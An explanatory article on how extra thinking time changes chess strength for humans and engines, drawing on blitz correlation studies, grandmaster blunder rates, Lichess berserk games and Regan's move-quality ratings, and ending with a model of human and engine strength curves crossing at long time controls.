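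More training isn't always an alternative to more search. Near the end of Braun's project, another nine hours of training barely changed the network's rating with 64 simulations, which averaged 2,374 in the first half and 2,377 in the second. Giving late versions of the network 400 simulations instead of 64 raised their ratings by between 311 and 379 points. Braun expected that training would need changes, such as a larger network or deeper searches, to produce another substantial gain.

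## How well blitz results match classical ratings in human players

Players who are strong in classical chess are usually strong in blitz too. In the best-known study, results in five-minute games accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings. This means that players stay in much the same order when all of them have less time, but it doesn't show that extra time is worth little to a human player.

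Psychologists usually divide chess thinking into search and recognition, in which a familiar arrangement of pieces brings a good move to mind almost at once. They can't switch off a person's search and measure what remains, as Braun did with a neural network, so they have done the nearest thing and taken away most of the time for it. Search is slower than recognition, so a shorter clock should hurt it more.

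### Burns's blitz tournaments

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, estimated how much of chess skill depends on fast processes by comparing results from three samples of blitz tournaments with the players' ratings, which came from slower games. Each player had 5 minutes for the whole blitz game, less than 5% of the usual time. The Chess Drum's *Does Speed Kill?* (2004) gives the average as 7.5 seconds a move, which is correct for a 40-move game.

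Burns reasoned that if players differ mainly in their fast processes, blitz should rank them in nearly the same order as their ratings. Blitz should also make players more equal, since it takes away time that better searchers would have used well, but this effect should be weaker among stronger players. The tournament results supported both predictions.

According to *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, the players' ranks in blitz accounted for 64% to 81% of the variance in their ranks by rating. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the correlations were 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means that one ranking predicts the other perfectly and 0 means that it doesn't help at all.

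Even if blitz results explain 81% of the variance in classical ratings, predictions of individual players' ratings can be well off. Suppose the ratings in a tournament have a standard deviation of 200 points, so that about two thirds of the players are within 200 points of the average. Guessing the average for every player would give a typical error of 200 points. If blitz results correlate with ratings at 0.9, using them reduces the typical error to 200 × √(1 − 0.81), or 87 points. At a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is 120 points.

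However, some of that error is luck. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* objects that Burns left 19% to 36% of the variance unexplained, but even a perfect match between blitz and classical strength would have left some unexplained. If each player in the invented tournament had 15 games, chance alone would throw the results off by about 80 points, and the correlation would be about 0.93, which explains 86% of the variance. The figure for Burns's best sample was 81%, not far below that.

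A single blitz game is much weaker evidence of a player's strength than a classical game. A rating formula proposed on ChessBase, a chess news site, gives it only 18% of the weight. But two players can finish 24 five-minute games in the four hours that one classical game may take, and under that formula those 24 games would count for more than four classical games.

### What a correlation leaves out

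The table shows three ways blitz could affect five invented players. All the numbers are on one scale, so a blitz strength of 2300 means that a player with 5 minutes would score 50% against a 2300 player with classical time.

| Player | Classical rating | Blitz: everyone loses 300 | Blitz: gaps halve | Blitz: no loss on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2600 | 2300 | 2100 | 2450 |
| Boris | 2400 | 2100 | 2000 | 2500 |
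| Chen | 2200 | 1900 | 1900 | 2250 |
| Dora | 2000 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
| Emil | 1800 | 1500 | 1700 | 1950 |
| Average loss | – | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Correlation with classical | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

If everyone loses 300 points, the correlation is perfect, and it would be just as perfect if everyone lost 30 points or 1,000. The formula shows why. If x is a player's distance from the average classical rating and y is the same player's distance from the average blitz strength, then

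correlation = sum of (x × y) / √(sum of x² × sum of y²)

The correlation depends only on how far each player is from the average, so a loss that all the players share doesn't affect it. In the last column, the products of these distances add up to 330,000 and their squares to 400,000 and 340,000, which gives a correlation of 0.89. This is the lowest of the three correlations, even though extra time adds no Elo on average in that column.

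When both players always have 5 minutes, no analysis of their scores can detect a loss of strength that both share. Suppose Anna is 200 points ahead of Boris with classical time, so she should score 76% against him. If both lose 300 points in blitz, she is still 200 points ahead and should still score 76%. Measuring the 300-point loss takes games in which one side has less time than the other, or an outside judge, such as an engine, to grade the moves.

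Burns found that players kept roughly the same ranking in blitz, which could happen even if they all played far below their ratings. *Speed Chess Study Proves Practice Makes Perfect*, an article on chess.com, missed this. It reported that, contrary to what one might expect, Burns had found that performance did not fall far below players' ratings without time to search.

### Narrow groups and separate rating pools

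Correlations also depend on how much the players in the sample differ. In the forum thread *How to estimate your FIDE rating (conversion formula inside)*, one member reported a correlation of 0.89 between blitz and classical ratings for more than 95,000 players on the chess site Lichess, each with at least 50 games at each speed. The typical error in predicting a blitz rating from a classical one was about 122 points.

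Those two numbers imply that the predicted ratings have a standard deviation of about 238 points. With the same error of 122 points, the correlation would be 0.63 in a group where the standard deviation was only 100, and 0.38 in a group where it was 50, as it might be among elite grandmasters. Blitz would still predict classical strength to within the same number of points in these narrower groups. The range of correlations from 0.8 to 0.9 in Burns's three samples could therefore come entirely from differences in who entered the tournaments.

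*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) gives the average ratings on chess.com in January 2024 as 641 for rapid and 640 for blitz. As with the engine lists, these averages come from separate rating pools, so the one-point difference doesn't measure how much the extra time helps.

FIDE keeps separate classical, rapid and blitz ratings, but the correlation between its blitz and classical ratings is hard to interpret because it has used classical ratings to adjust some blitz ratings. Sabrina de San Vicente (2022), who chaired FIDE's Qualification Commission, proposed a one-off correction for players whose rapid or blitz rating was more than 100 points below their classical rating. In October 2022, FIDE raised those ratings to exactly 100 points below the player's classical rating.

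*FIDE's blunder on Elo that nobody noticed* (ChessSociety, 2022) estimated beforehand that the change would raise the blitz ratings of 26,311 players by an average of about 200 points. Many were young players who had earned a blitz rating as small children and had played little rated blitz since. Abhimanyu Mishra, a 13-year-old grandmaster, had a classical rating of 2549 but a blitz rating of 1682.

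Out-of-date ratings like Mishra's make the correlation between blitz and classical ratings too low on the older lists. On the lists just after the change, the correlation is too high because FIDE had calculated thousands of the blitz ratings from the classical ones. The 100-point gap was an administrative choice, not an estimate of how much worse people play with less time.

Classical ratings don't all reflect the same amount of thinking time. Under the rules FIDE summarised when it announced a trial of shorter classical games, the minimum is 120 minutes for players rated 2400 or more, 90 minutes for those rated 1800 to 2399, and 60 minutes for those below 1800. Five-minute blitz gives a grandmaster one 24th of the minimum and a club player rated below 1800 one 12th, so switching to blitz can halve a grandmaster's usual thinking time once more than it halves the club player's.

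Raab and colleagues found much weaker correlations than the Lichess one. In their survey of 92 German players, the correlation was 0.42 between FIDE rating and online blitz rating, and −0.14 between online blitz and classical ratings. A narrow range of players can't explain the weak correlations, because the blitz ratings had a standard deviation of 294 points. The researchers were not surprised that non-experts' ratings differ. But the Lichess figure deserves far more weight, because the players in this survey reported their own ratings, only 41 gave a classical one, and some of the published confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates.

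Even so, fast and slow chess may not be quite the same ability. In *Science of Chess*, Balas ran a factor analysis, which groups measurements that rise and fall together, on the ratings of Lichess players. Blitz grouped with bullet, which is even faster, while classical grouped with correspondence chess and puzzles. Rapid was on its own. Balas calls this a quick first pass, and it is compatible with a correlation of 0.89, since two ratings can correlate strongly while each correlates even more strongly with something else.

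### Rating gaps in faster games

*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) found that differences in skill predicted results less well as time controls got shorter. This held both for players of various strengths on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. The finding is the opposite of what we would expect if strong players depended mainly on recognition. In that case, their play should suffer less than weak players' when time runs short, and the stronger player should win at least as reliably in blitz as in slow games.

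The invented players show how this finding and Burns's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In the column where gaps halve, Anna's lead over Boris falls from 200 points to 100, and her expected score from 76% to 64%. Every gap between the players predicts results less well than before, but the correlation is still 1. Burns's comparison of ranks would have shown no change, apart from some extra noise, because no two players swap places.

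A correlation below 1 is also enough to weaken the predictions. If blitz and classical strengths vary equally and correlate at 0.9, players 200 points apart in classical chess are on average 180 points apart in blitz. The favourite's expected score falls from 76% to 74%, or to about 72% if the correlation is 0.8. Burns's figures would therefore explain a small part of what van Harreveld and colleagues found, and his second prediction, that blitz makes players more equal, would explain the rest.

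Burns expected the levelling to fade as skill rises and found support for that in his tournaments, but van Harreveld and colleagues concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) supports van Harreveld and colleagues. It examined blunders in games with 3 minutes a side on FICS, another internet server. Players with more time left blundered less, and the relative improvement was greater for higher-rated players.

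If extra time cuts a strong player's blunders from 4 in 100 moves to 2, and a weak player's from 20 to 15, the strong player has the larger relative improvement, but the weak player avoids more blunders. The data also cover only the seconds left within a 3-minute game, so they don't establish what happens between blitz and classical.

In the same study, players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, presumably because those who saw the right move played it quickly while the others kept looking. The time a player chooses to spend on a move is therefore a poor guide to how much extra time helps, and a useful comparison has to vary the time available.

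Blitz may hurt strong players more because everyone blunders more in it, but weak players blunder often anyway. This is one explanation in van Harreveld and colleagues' paper, as Sigaty (2011) summarised it in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Skill*, on a forum for players of the board game Go. For example, if a strong player makes 5 blunders per 1,000 moves and a weak one makes 20, and blitz adds 5 to each, the weak player goes from blundering four times as often as the strong one to two and a half times as often.

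That explanation holds even if the two players think in the same way. Blitz adds ways to lose that have little to do with search, such as running out of time in a won position or moving a piece to the wrong square in a hurry. Another forum member quoted one of the paper's authors as saying that luck, bluff and coping with stress matter relatively more in very fast games. Anything that adds random losses will shrink the gaps between players, so the finding about results is better supported than the conclusion about slow processes.

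Another member of the forum gave a contrary anecdote from Go, recalling a Japanese professional's claim that amateurs need at least two more handicap stones against professionals in blitz than in slow games. That would mean the weaker player loses more from hurrying. A member who had played a professional at both speeds found that it depended on whether the amateur knew how to convert the handicap into a win. Both reports are only recollections, and Go may differ from chess in this respect.

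The gaps between human players are larger in slow games than in fast ones. Draws can't explain this, because they are usually more common in slower games and should make the gaps there look smaller, as they do between engines.

This means that a strong human player gains more Elo from a longer clock than a weak one does, at least if protection from accidents counts as part of the gain. Stockfish 17 likewise gains more from a doubling than Stockfish 14. The correlation in Burns's study could not have shown that strong human players gain more, and the shrinking gaps still don't show how much either player gains.

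### Kasparov against national teams

Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played a series of matches, each against four to eight members of a national team at once. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, calculated that he played only slightly below his tournament rating in these matches. They argued that simultaneous play leaves little time to look ahead, so recognition must contribute much more to skill at that level than search does.

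In Kasparov's simultaneous matches, he had to divide his attention while each opponent had only one game to think about, so the scores can measure his loss of strength in a way that blitz tournaments can't. His playing strength fell by about 100 Elo points. If six boards left him a sixth of the usual time for each, that would be around 40 points per halving of his time. But he also lost the chance to think during his opponents' turns, which a shorter clock alone would not have taken away.

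The estimate is rough. Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, added four more matches and reported a median performance of 2682, with the middle half of the results spanning about 200 points. Much of that spread is probably luck, since chance alone would spread the middle half over some 135 points in six-game matches with half the games drawn. All the matches were also played by the same unusual player.

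Lassiter's *The Relative Contributions of Recognition and Search-Evaluation Processes to High-Level Chess Performance* (2000) criticized the study, and Gobet and Simon replied in the same journal. Van Harreveld and colleagues later objected to the word "slight", because losing 100 points would have dropped Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth at the time of the matches, and to about 60th by the time they were writing. At that lower rating, he would have scored 36% against himself at full strength.

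Kasparov played about 100 points weaker when he played six games at once. That was a small part of his lead of many hundreds of points over an ordinary club player, but it was his entire lead over the tenth-best player in the world. This doesn't show that search separated him from his rivals, because they would also have lost points if they had played six games at once.

Gobet and Simon's conclusion also assumes that Kasparov did little searching. A player with six simultaneous games can play routine moves immediately and save time for the few positions that need calculation. Kasparov's results show that he could play very well with much less time per game, but not how he used that time.

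An older experiment by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall is weaker evidence for the same view. Two grandmasters rated the quality of moves played by three masters and three class B (average club) players in blitz and slower games. The club players' moves got worse in blitz, while the masters' hardly did. But in the slow games, the ratings didn't separate the masters from the club players, whom the masters should have beaten almost every time. If the method missed a difference that large, it could easily have missed the effect of blitz on the masters.

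### Grandmasters' blunders in rapid and classical games

In *Visualization, pattern recognition, and forward search* (2003), Chabris and Hearst used a chess program instead of human judges. They analyzed hundreds of games by 23 grandmasters. Some were classical games, and the rest were rapid and blindfold games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco. Blindfold games are played without sight of the board. The rapid and blindfold games allowed under 30 seconds a move on average, and the classical games about three minutes. Chabris and Hearst generally counted a move as a blunder if the program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move.

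| Type of game | Blunders per 1,000 moves | Moves per blunder |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 5.02 | 199 |
| Rapid | 6.85 | 146 |
| Rapid, blindfold | 7.63 | 131 |

In 40-move games, a grandmaster would blunder about once every five classical games and more than once every four rapid games. Blunders in rapid games were also about half a pawn larger. The same pattern appeared when Chabris and Hearst counted only errors of more than 3, 6 or 9 pawns. They concluded that extra time substantially helps even grandmasters, and that both recognition and search matter. The difference between ordinary rapid and blindfold games was small enough to be due to chance.

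Gobet agreed that players do worse with less time but disputed that the difference was substantial. The players had less than a sixth of the time and made 36.5% more blunders, which is less than two extra blunders in 1,000 moves. The increase works out at about 13% for each halving of the time. Gobet argued that if search were the key to their skill, cutting it by a factor of six should have hurt their play more.

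This argument is weaker than it looks, because search depth grows with the logarithm of thinking time. A program that examined all 30 moves in every position would lose only about half of one half-move of depth if its time were cut sixfold. Engines, which depend on search for much of their strength, also lose a moderate amount of strength when given a sixth of the time. A small loss would therefore be expected if players relied mostly on recognition, but it might also be expected if they relied heavily on search.

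Gobet himself pointed out that nobody can convert 36.5% more blunders into a loss of strength without knowing how often weaker players blunder. The effect of the clock is modest if players rated 50 points lower blunder that much more often, but large if it takes a 300-point difference to produce the same increase.

Gobet also objected that large blunders are only a small part of what goes wrong at this level, where accumulated small errors decide more games. That is fair, but it could mean that Chabris and Hearst underestimated the harm from hurrying. He also noted that their statistical test treats every move as independent, although one blunder may lead to another and a few players may have made most of them. That makes the exact size of the increase less certain. Chabris and Hearst wrote a rebuttal in 2005, but neither it nor Gobet's reply was published.

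### Recognition during search

Time limits are a poor way to separate recognition from search, though the whole debate relies on them to do so. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) challenges the assumption that blitz players don't calculate, and also finds that stronger players calculate more accurately. If so, stronger players could keep their lead in blitz partly by searching better in a few seconds, and the high correlation that Burns found would not measure recognition alone.

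More thinking time also allows more pattern recognition. In William Chase and Herbert Simon's 1973 theory, a player recognises patterns in the current position and again in each position that comes up while looking ahead. Leela Chess Zero uses its network in much the same way. Chabris and Hearst agreed that more time gives a skilled player more chances to recognise patterns as well as to analyse. The improvement from extra time therefore doesn't measure search alone.

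Gobet had built a computer model of this process, called SEARCH. With 150,000 stored patterns, roughly as many as a grandmaster has, it takes 85% of the moves it considers from memorised patterns and the other 15% from general rules of thumb. The patterns suggest moves quickly, which makes deeper search easier, but they also provide good evaluations, which make it less necessary. Nobody has measured these percentages in a grandmaster.

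Showing players a position only briefly isolates recognition better than blitz does. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) gave 63 players a short look at a series of positions and asked them to evaluate each one. The players ranged from candidate masters to some of the world's best. Skill accounted for 44% of the variance in their errors, a correlation of about 0.66. That is high for a group without any weak players, and it is good evidence that stronger players understand more at first sight.

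Raab and colleagues gave 92 players 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives and four minutes to calculate before making a final choice. The players stayed with their first move in only 37% of cases, and it was not significantly better than the alternatives they thought of later. The experiment repeated an earlier one with 34 stronger players, in which the first move was better than the later ones and the time limit made no difference to the best players' moves. However, both experiments used only four positions, and players who find the best move within 15 seconds can't improve on it in the next four minutes.

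The oldest claim for the role of recognition in chess skill comes from Adriaan de Groot, who studied chess players' thinking in the 1940s. He judged that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long, or about seven and a half doublings. De Groot compared the players' understanding, not their results, so this doesn't measure a time handicap, but it suggests that a large gap in human skill can outweigh a very large difference in time.

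## What halving the clock costs a human player

In games of three to five minutes, a human player with half the usual time plays about 160 Elo points worse. Between rapid and classical chess, each halving seems to lower performance by closer to 100 points. The chess engine Komodo loses less than that when its time is halved at similar time controls, though the human figures come from rougher methods than the engine tests.

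### Half the clock in online tournaments

Before a tournament game on Lichess, a player can "berserk", which halves their own clock but not their opponent's. If they win, they earn an extra tournament point. Humans rarely play at time odds elsewhere, so these are about the only large sample of such games.

*Fair time handicaps*, an article on Lichess, used tens of thousands of these games to work out how much time a strong player should give a weaker one. Its author kept games in which only the stronger player had berserked and both players were rated between 1500 and 2300, then used the Elo formula to find the rating at which the stronger player performed. In 5-minute games this was 155 points below the player's real rating, so an 1800 player who berserks plays like a 1645 player. The gap was 168 points in 3-minute games and 293 points in 1-minute games.

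The jump at one minute may come from the time players spend moving the pieces, rather than from a steep version of the diminishing returns seen in engines. That time doesn't shrink when the clock does. For example, a player who spends half a second on the mouse for each of 40 moves uses 20 seconds a game.

| Game | Cost of halving the clock | Thinking time before and after | Cost per halving of thinking time |
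|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 155 | 280 and 130 seconds | 140 |
| 3 minutes | 168 | 160 and 70 seconds | 141 |
| 1 minute | 293 | 40 and 10 seconds | 147 |

On this assumption, berserking in a 1-minute game cuts thinking time to a quarter, and players lose about the same number of Elo points per halving of thinking time in all three kinds of game. The 20 seconds is a guess that happens to make the figures agree. With 10 seconds, the figures in the last column would be 148, 154 and 222. Online players can also save time by entering a reply before the opponent has moved. So the three results don't show whether the value of thinking time shrinks between half a minute and five minutes.

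Other biases affect all three figures, in different directions. Berserking is optional, and players who choose it are probably better than average at playing fast, so the typical player would lose more than 155 points. Some may also be improving quickly and be stronger than their ratings, which again makes the handicap look too small. But a player who berserks for the bonus point may take risks to avoid a draw, or may not take the game very seriously, and the analysis would count the lost points as an effect of the clock.

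Players who berserk always face weaker opponents, and the article compares their results with the Elo formula rather than with similar games in which nobody berserked. This matters because Berg found that weaker humans do slightly better against much stronger ones than the formula predicts. If a favourite rated 300 points higher berserks and scores 70%, the estimated loss is about 155 points, because the formula predicts 85% with a full clock. If such favourites really score only 82% with a full clock, the true loss is nearer 120 points.

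Halving a player's clock also cuts their thinking time by less than half, because humans think during the opponent's turns. If both players in a 5-minute game use all their time, each has ten minutes to think. A player who berserks still has seven and a half. Halving a player's thinking speed would slow them during the opponent's turns as well as their own, so it should hurt their results more than berserking does.

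The article aimed to set time handicaps for over-the-board games at 4 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, so it had to estimate the rating loss from larger reductions in time. A curve fitted to its three results gave a loss of 156 points for half the time and about 343 for a quarter, so the second halving takes away about 187 more. The estimates for half and a quarter both include an allowance of 30 seconds for moving the pieces. The 343 is calculated, since no player in the data had a quarter of the opponent's time, and three results are too few to test the curve's shape.

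Five friends then tried the handicaps in a tournament of 20 games. When the strongest player had White against the weakest, who was rated 248 points lower, they started with 1:01 and 4:00 respectively, plus 2 seconds a move. The higher-rated players scored 10½ out of 20. That is encouraging, but with so few games the handicaps could easily have been 100 points too generous or too harsh.

### Ratings computed from the moves

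Berserking exists only in fast online chess. For longer games, the best estimates come from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master who uses a chess engine to rate players by the quality of their moves. His method can detect a drop in playing strength that both players share, which the blitz results in Burns's study could not.

As Regan (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, the method starts with a model of how a player chooses among the legal moves. If the best move has probability p₁, a move that is worse by δ has probability

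p = p₁^(exp((δ/s)^c))

Here δ is measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is already well ahead. A small s means the player notices small differences between moves, and a large c means the player seldom makes large mistakes. If the best move has a 50% chance of being played, a move that is a tenth of a pawn worse has a 12% chance with the values Regan fitted to 2700-rated players and an 18% chance with the values for 2200-rated players.

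To rate a set of games, Regan finds the s and c that fit them best, calculates the average error a player with those values would make on a fixed collection of positions, and converts that error into a rating. In the 2012 version,

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

so an average error of 0.057 pawns corresponds to about 2690 and one of 0.088 to about 2210. Later versions use newer engines and a different curve, but the principle is the same.

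Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, found that play at the usual rapid control, 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, was 240 points below classical standard. Play at the usual blitz control, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, was 575 points below. Both figures are accurate to within about 25 points. Over 60 moves, the common classical control allows 150 minutes, the rapid one 25 and the blitz one 5. Going from classical to rapid therefore divides the time by six, which is 2.58 halvings, and lowers the standard of play by 93 points per halving. Going from rapid to blitz divides the time by five, which is 2.32 halvings, and lowers the standard by another 335 points, or 144 per halving.

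The difference between 93 and 144 points per halving is uncertain. In a 2018 blog post, *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws*, Regan had put the drop at the World Rapid Championship, with the same 15+10 control, at 280 to 290 points. If that is right, the drops per halving become about 110 and 125, which are hardly different. The result also depends on the length of the classical games. Some elite events allow 210 minutes for 60 moves, and from that starting point the 240-point drop is only 78 points per halving.

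The 2018 post also reports a drop of 200 to 210 points at 25 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, the time control used in the Monaco rapid tournaments. That is about 98 points per halving. The only figure for smaller reductions is an informed guess by Greg Shahade, another International Master. He thought that cutting classical time by 25% to 30% would lower performance by about 30 points, or roughly 60 to 70 points per halving, and Regan found this about right.

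Converting errors into a rating doesn't seem to distort the result, as it could if the relation between them bent sharply. Regan's course notes, *CSE702 Week 2+: Elo Ratings and Raw Metrics*, plot two simple measures of accuracy against players' ratings, and the lines are nearly straight for both classical play and online blitz. Also, a 2700 player who loses 575 points ends up at 2125, well inside the range for which Regan has plenty of games.

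It is less clear that a grandmaster whose blitz play measures 2125 would score 50% against a 2125 player with classical time. Regan notes that the balance between s and c shifts in faster games, so the two players would make different kinds of mistakes. The method also doesn't count losses on time, and it may undervalue moves that set the opponent problems. When both players are hurrying, each faces weaker resistance, which could make their moves look better than they are.

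Individual players also differ. Magnus Carlsen's moves in the rapid tiebreak of the 2018 world championship rated 2945, higher than his moves in the classical games, and those in the 2016 tiebreak rated 2835. The margins of error are about 190 and 250 points respectively, which could hide some loss of strength. A reader of *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* asked whether the 2018 figure was high because Carlsen's opponent, Fabiano Caruana, was also short of time. Regan agreed that a one-sided win often inflates the winner's numbers, but said that the 2575 rating of Caruana's moves was normal for rapid.

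Kasparov's loss of about 100 points in simultaneous matches is also much smaller than the 240 points or more that Regan's measure gives for a sixfold cut in thinking time. Kasparov could divide his time unevenly between games, and he may also have been unusually good at playing fast.

An independent comparison of grandmasters suggests that they play much worse with less time. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* compared the classical and blitz games of 20 grandmasters at the 1998 and 1999 Wijk aan Zee tournaments. Players had about 3 minutes a move in classical games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. The sample had 104 pairs of games, matched so that each player met the same opponents at both speeds. The average error per move rose from 0.20 pawns in classical games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

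Regan's scale supplies a rough version of the conversion that Gobet said was missing. On the 2012 version, a 2200 player's average error is 54% larger than a 2700 player's. The grandmasters' error grew by 90%, which suggests a loss of more than 500 points over 4.6 halvings, or over 110 per halving. This probably exaggerates the loss, because the Wijk aan Zee figures count an error in a lopsided position at full size and Regan's do not. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that playing fast weakens grandmasters' play only a little.

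### Where the extra time goes

Within a single game, slower moves tend to be worse, in both classical chess and online blitz. For players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship, Regan rated the moves made within 30 seconds at 2860 and those that took five to ten minutes at 1460. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, found the same tendency in more than 80,000 moves from classical games between players rated at least 2500. Hard positions take longer, so this pattern doesn't show that thinking longer makes a move worse. When Sunde and colleagues compared moves that had taken equally long, they found that players with more time left on the clock chose better ones.

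In the world championship matches that *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* examined, players had 150 minutes for 40 moves and then received another hour. Their average error grew steadily from move 21 to move 40, then fell sharply over the next five moves. Positions don't suddenly become easy at move 41, so most of that fall is probably due to the extra time.

Another way to hold the position fixed is to compare people with a program that imitates them. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes two such programs, only one of which takes the clock into account. In positions where humans were very short of time and moved in 1.2 seconds on average, the program that ignored the clock lost about 0.15 pawns less per move than the humans did. The program that used the clock came within 0.014 pawns of the human average. People therefore play the same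 positions worse in a time scramble, though the comparison is with average human play rather than unhurried play.

The benefit of more thinking time depends heavily on the position. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 moves from each of two common Lichess positions, in games ranging from one minute to 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. They measured the value of thinking by comparing Stockfish's choice after looking one half-move ahead with its choice after looking 15 ahead. In one position the choices were the same, so the measured value of thinking was zero. In the other, the deeper choice raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

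Players with longer time controls thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much larger in the one where extra thought improved their moves. The improvement was quick at first and then levelled off. Weaker players improved most, while stronger ones already chose good moves in the fastest games.

That plateau doesn't establish a general limit, because players who have found the best move in a position can't do any better however long they think. Strong players find it sooner, which leaves them less to gain from extra time in this position but is little evidence of what they would gain in a harder one. Players also choose their own time controls, so those who play slow games may differ from those who play one-minute games. The result is compatible with the evidence from whole games that longer clocks widen the gap between strong and weak players, because a whole game contains problems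 that a weak player would miss at any speed.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* found that measures of a position's difficulty predicted blunders significantly better than either the player's rating or the time available. It used endgames with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of every move under perfect play, so blunders could be identified with certainty.

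Humans therefore have reason to spend their time selectively, and they do. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to about 12.5 million Lichess games. As the value of thinking rose from nothing to 40 percentage points, players spent an average of 6.7 seconds longer on the move in 10-minute games and 0.67 seconds longer in 1-minute games. Stronger players matched their time to its value more closely at every time control, though Russek and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is modest. This closer matching may be one reason a longer clock helps strong players more.

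In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), 30 people played 4-in-a-row, a simpler game than chess, against computers on a board of four rows and nine columns. Each game had a random limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. The researchers fitted a model of each player's search to the moves and found that players looked further ahead with longer limits, but their playing strength didn't rise. The estimated effect on strength was slightly negative and could have been due to chance.

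Judging by the model, players overlooked more features of the board when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search. Kuperwajs and colleagues suspect that chess players on Lichess avoid this because they badly want to win. That seems plausible, since the 4-in-a-row players were recruits in a psychology experiment. They were also far less practised than most rated chess players, and an inexperienced player may not know how to use 20 seconds. The experiment is evidence that extra search doesn't guarantee better play, but it's a poor guide to how much an expert gains from more time.

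### The human and engine figures side by side

fastgm's test of Komodo 9.3 covered some of the same clock times. The table treats Komodo's gain from a doubling as the cost of a halving and counts all clocks over 60 moves. Where the human step falls between two or more of Komodo's, it gives the range.

| Cut in clock time | Human evidence | Human cost per halving | Komodo's cost per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
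| 1 minute to 30 seconds | Berserk games | 293 | 133 |
| 3 minutes to 90 seconds | Berserk games | 168 | 101–112 |
| 5 minutes to 2½ | Berserk games | 155 | 93–101 |
| 25 minutes to 5 | Regan | 144 | 59–93 |
| 150 minutes to 25 | Regan | 93 | 51–59, measured only up to 68 minutes |

Humans lose more in every row. The curve fitted to fastgm's games also gives smaller losses for Komodo over the whole range. Komodo would lose 122 points relative to a slow classical control at 15 minutes plus 9 seconds a move, and 319 at 3 minutes plus 1.8 seconds. Regan's figures for humans at nearly the same controls are 240 and 575, almost twice as large.

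Some of that difference probably comes from how strength was measured. Komodo's figures are based on game results, and they shrink because strong engines draw many of their slower games. Regan's figures are based on the moves instead. The human column also mixes amateurs playing online with masters playing in person, so its smooth decline is partly coincidence.

Minutes are also a poor way to compare humans with engines, because the number of positions an engine examines in a minute depends on its hardware. If fastgm had used a computer eight times as fast, Komodo's figures would have appeared at one-eighth the thinking time. Counting positions would be fairer, but then the human and engine ranges don't overlap. Houdini's tests began at 2,000 positions per move, where a doubling was worth 303 points, and human experts are believed to examine far fewer positions than programs do. Because human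 search is so slow, a human with a classical clock may be on a steeper part of the curve than any engine in these tests.

The engines' clock times also overlap only partly with those humans use. In its fastest games, Komodo had 16 seconds for 60 moves, which is too little for any human. Fastgm's longest games were too short to cover most of the range between rapid and classical chess.

Regan's figures can also be read as time odds, at least for the quality of moves. A 2800 player with 5 minutes would play about as well as a 2225 player with 150 minutes, so 30 times as much time makes up for 575 points of skill. Six times as much makes up for 240 points. These odds come from giving strong players less time, so they don't show how much the 2225 player would gain from 30 times the classical allowance.

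## Correspondence chess and the 1997 computers: when more time changes who is stronger

A human who gains more than an engine from each doubling of thinking time can be weaker at five minutes a game and stronger at five days. The figures for masters and Komodo suggest that this can happen. Masters lose about 575 points going from slow classical chess to blitz by Regan's measure, while Komodo loses about 319 by the curve fitted to fastgm's games. An engine 200 points stronger than a master at blitz would then be about 50 points weaker in classical chess. This estimate is loose because the two figures come from different methods and Komodo is much newer than the programs that masters could still beat. Games between humans and older machines are a better test, but there are few of them.

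### Two lines that cross

Suppose we plot playing strength against the logarithm of thinking time, so that each doubling is one step to the right. In this made-up example, a machine has a strength of 2700 at 5 minutes a game, and a human has a strength of 2400. The machine gains 50 points per doubling and the human gains 100. Both strengths are measured against the same opponents, whose thinking time stays fixed.

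| Thinking time for each side | Machine | Human | Human's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2700 | 2400 | 15% |
| 40 minutes | 2850 | 2700 | 30% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 3000 | 3000 | 50% |
| 5 days | 3225 | 3449 | 78% |

The gap starts at 300 Elo points and shrinks by 50 with each doubling of thinking time, so the two sides are equally strong after six doublings. In general, the number of doublings needed is the starting gap divided by the difference between the two sides' gains per doubling. The same model could describe AI agents and human experts working under different time budgets.

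Even at time limits where the human is stronger, the machine can catch up if it alone gets more time. With five days each, it is 224 Elo points behind. At 50 points per doubling, it needs another 4.5 doublings to draw level, or about 22 times as long as the human.

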